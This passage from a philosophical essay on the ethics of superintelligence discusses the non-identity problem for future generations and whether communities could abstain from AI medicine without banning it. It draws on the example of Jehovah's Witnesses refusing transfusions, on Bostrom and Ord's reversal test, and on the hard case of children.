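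For the distant future, it isn't clear that anyone has a claim of this kind. Superintelligence would change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two nearly everyone alive would be a different person from those who would have lived without it. Nobody born then could say that the other choice would have made her life better, because under that choice she would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Limited aggregation offers little help here because it compares what particular people stand to gain or lose. We can still compare how good the lives in each future would be, but that again means weighing totals of meaning and welfare.

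### Abstaining without a ban

An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion even if she will die without it. Doctors respect her refusal because she is the one who will be harmed, but nobody thinks her beliefs entitle her to close the blood banks. People who value being needed could refuse AI medicine in the same way and live among others who had also refused it. Some of them could then have a vocation caring for the sick without denying AI medicine to anyone who wanted it, because each patient would have given up her own claim to it.

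Bostrom and Ord expect that some groups would decline an enhancement, perhaps for religious reasons, which could increase inequality. People who abstained from superintelligence might likewise fall far behind in health and influence. Bostrom and Ord would apply the reversal test here too and ask whether it would be better to make the people who want the benefit slightly worse off than they are now. If not, inequality alone is a poor reason to deny it to them.

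Children are the hard case. Courts in Britain and the United States have often ordered transfusions for the young children of Jehovah's Witnesses, because parents may give up their own lives for a belief but not their child's. An abstaining community would probably have to send its sick children to outside hospitals, and its own surgeons would no longer treat them.

Abstaining can't restore anyone's chance to be first, but it would show what people are willing to give up for a vocation when their own lives are at stake. Fear of death can make people abandon things they value, so if a surgeon went to an AI hospital for her own cancer, her choice would not prove that her vocation meant little to her. But she would find it very hard to explain why a stranger with the same cancer should have gone without that treatment.
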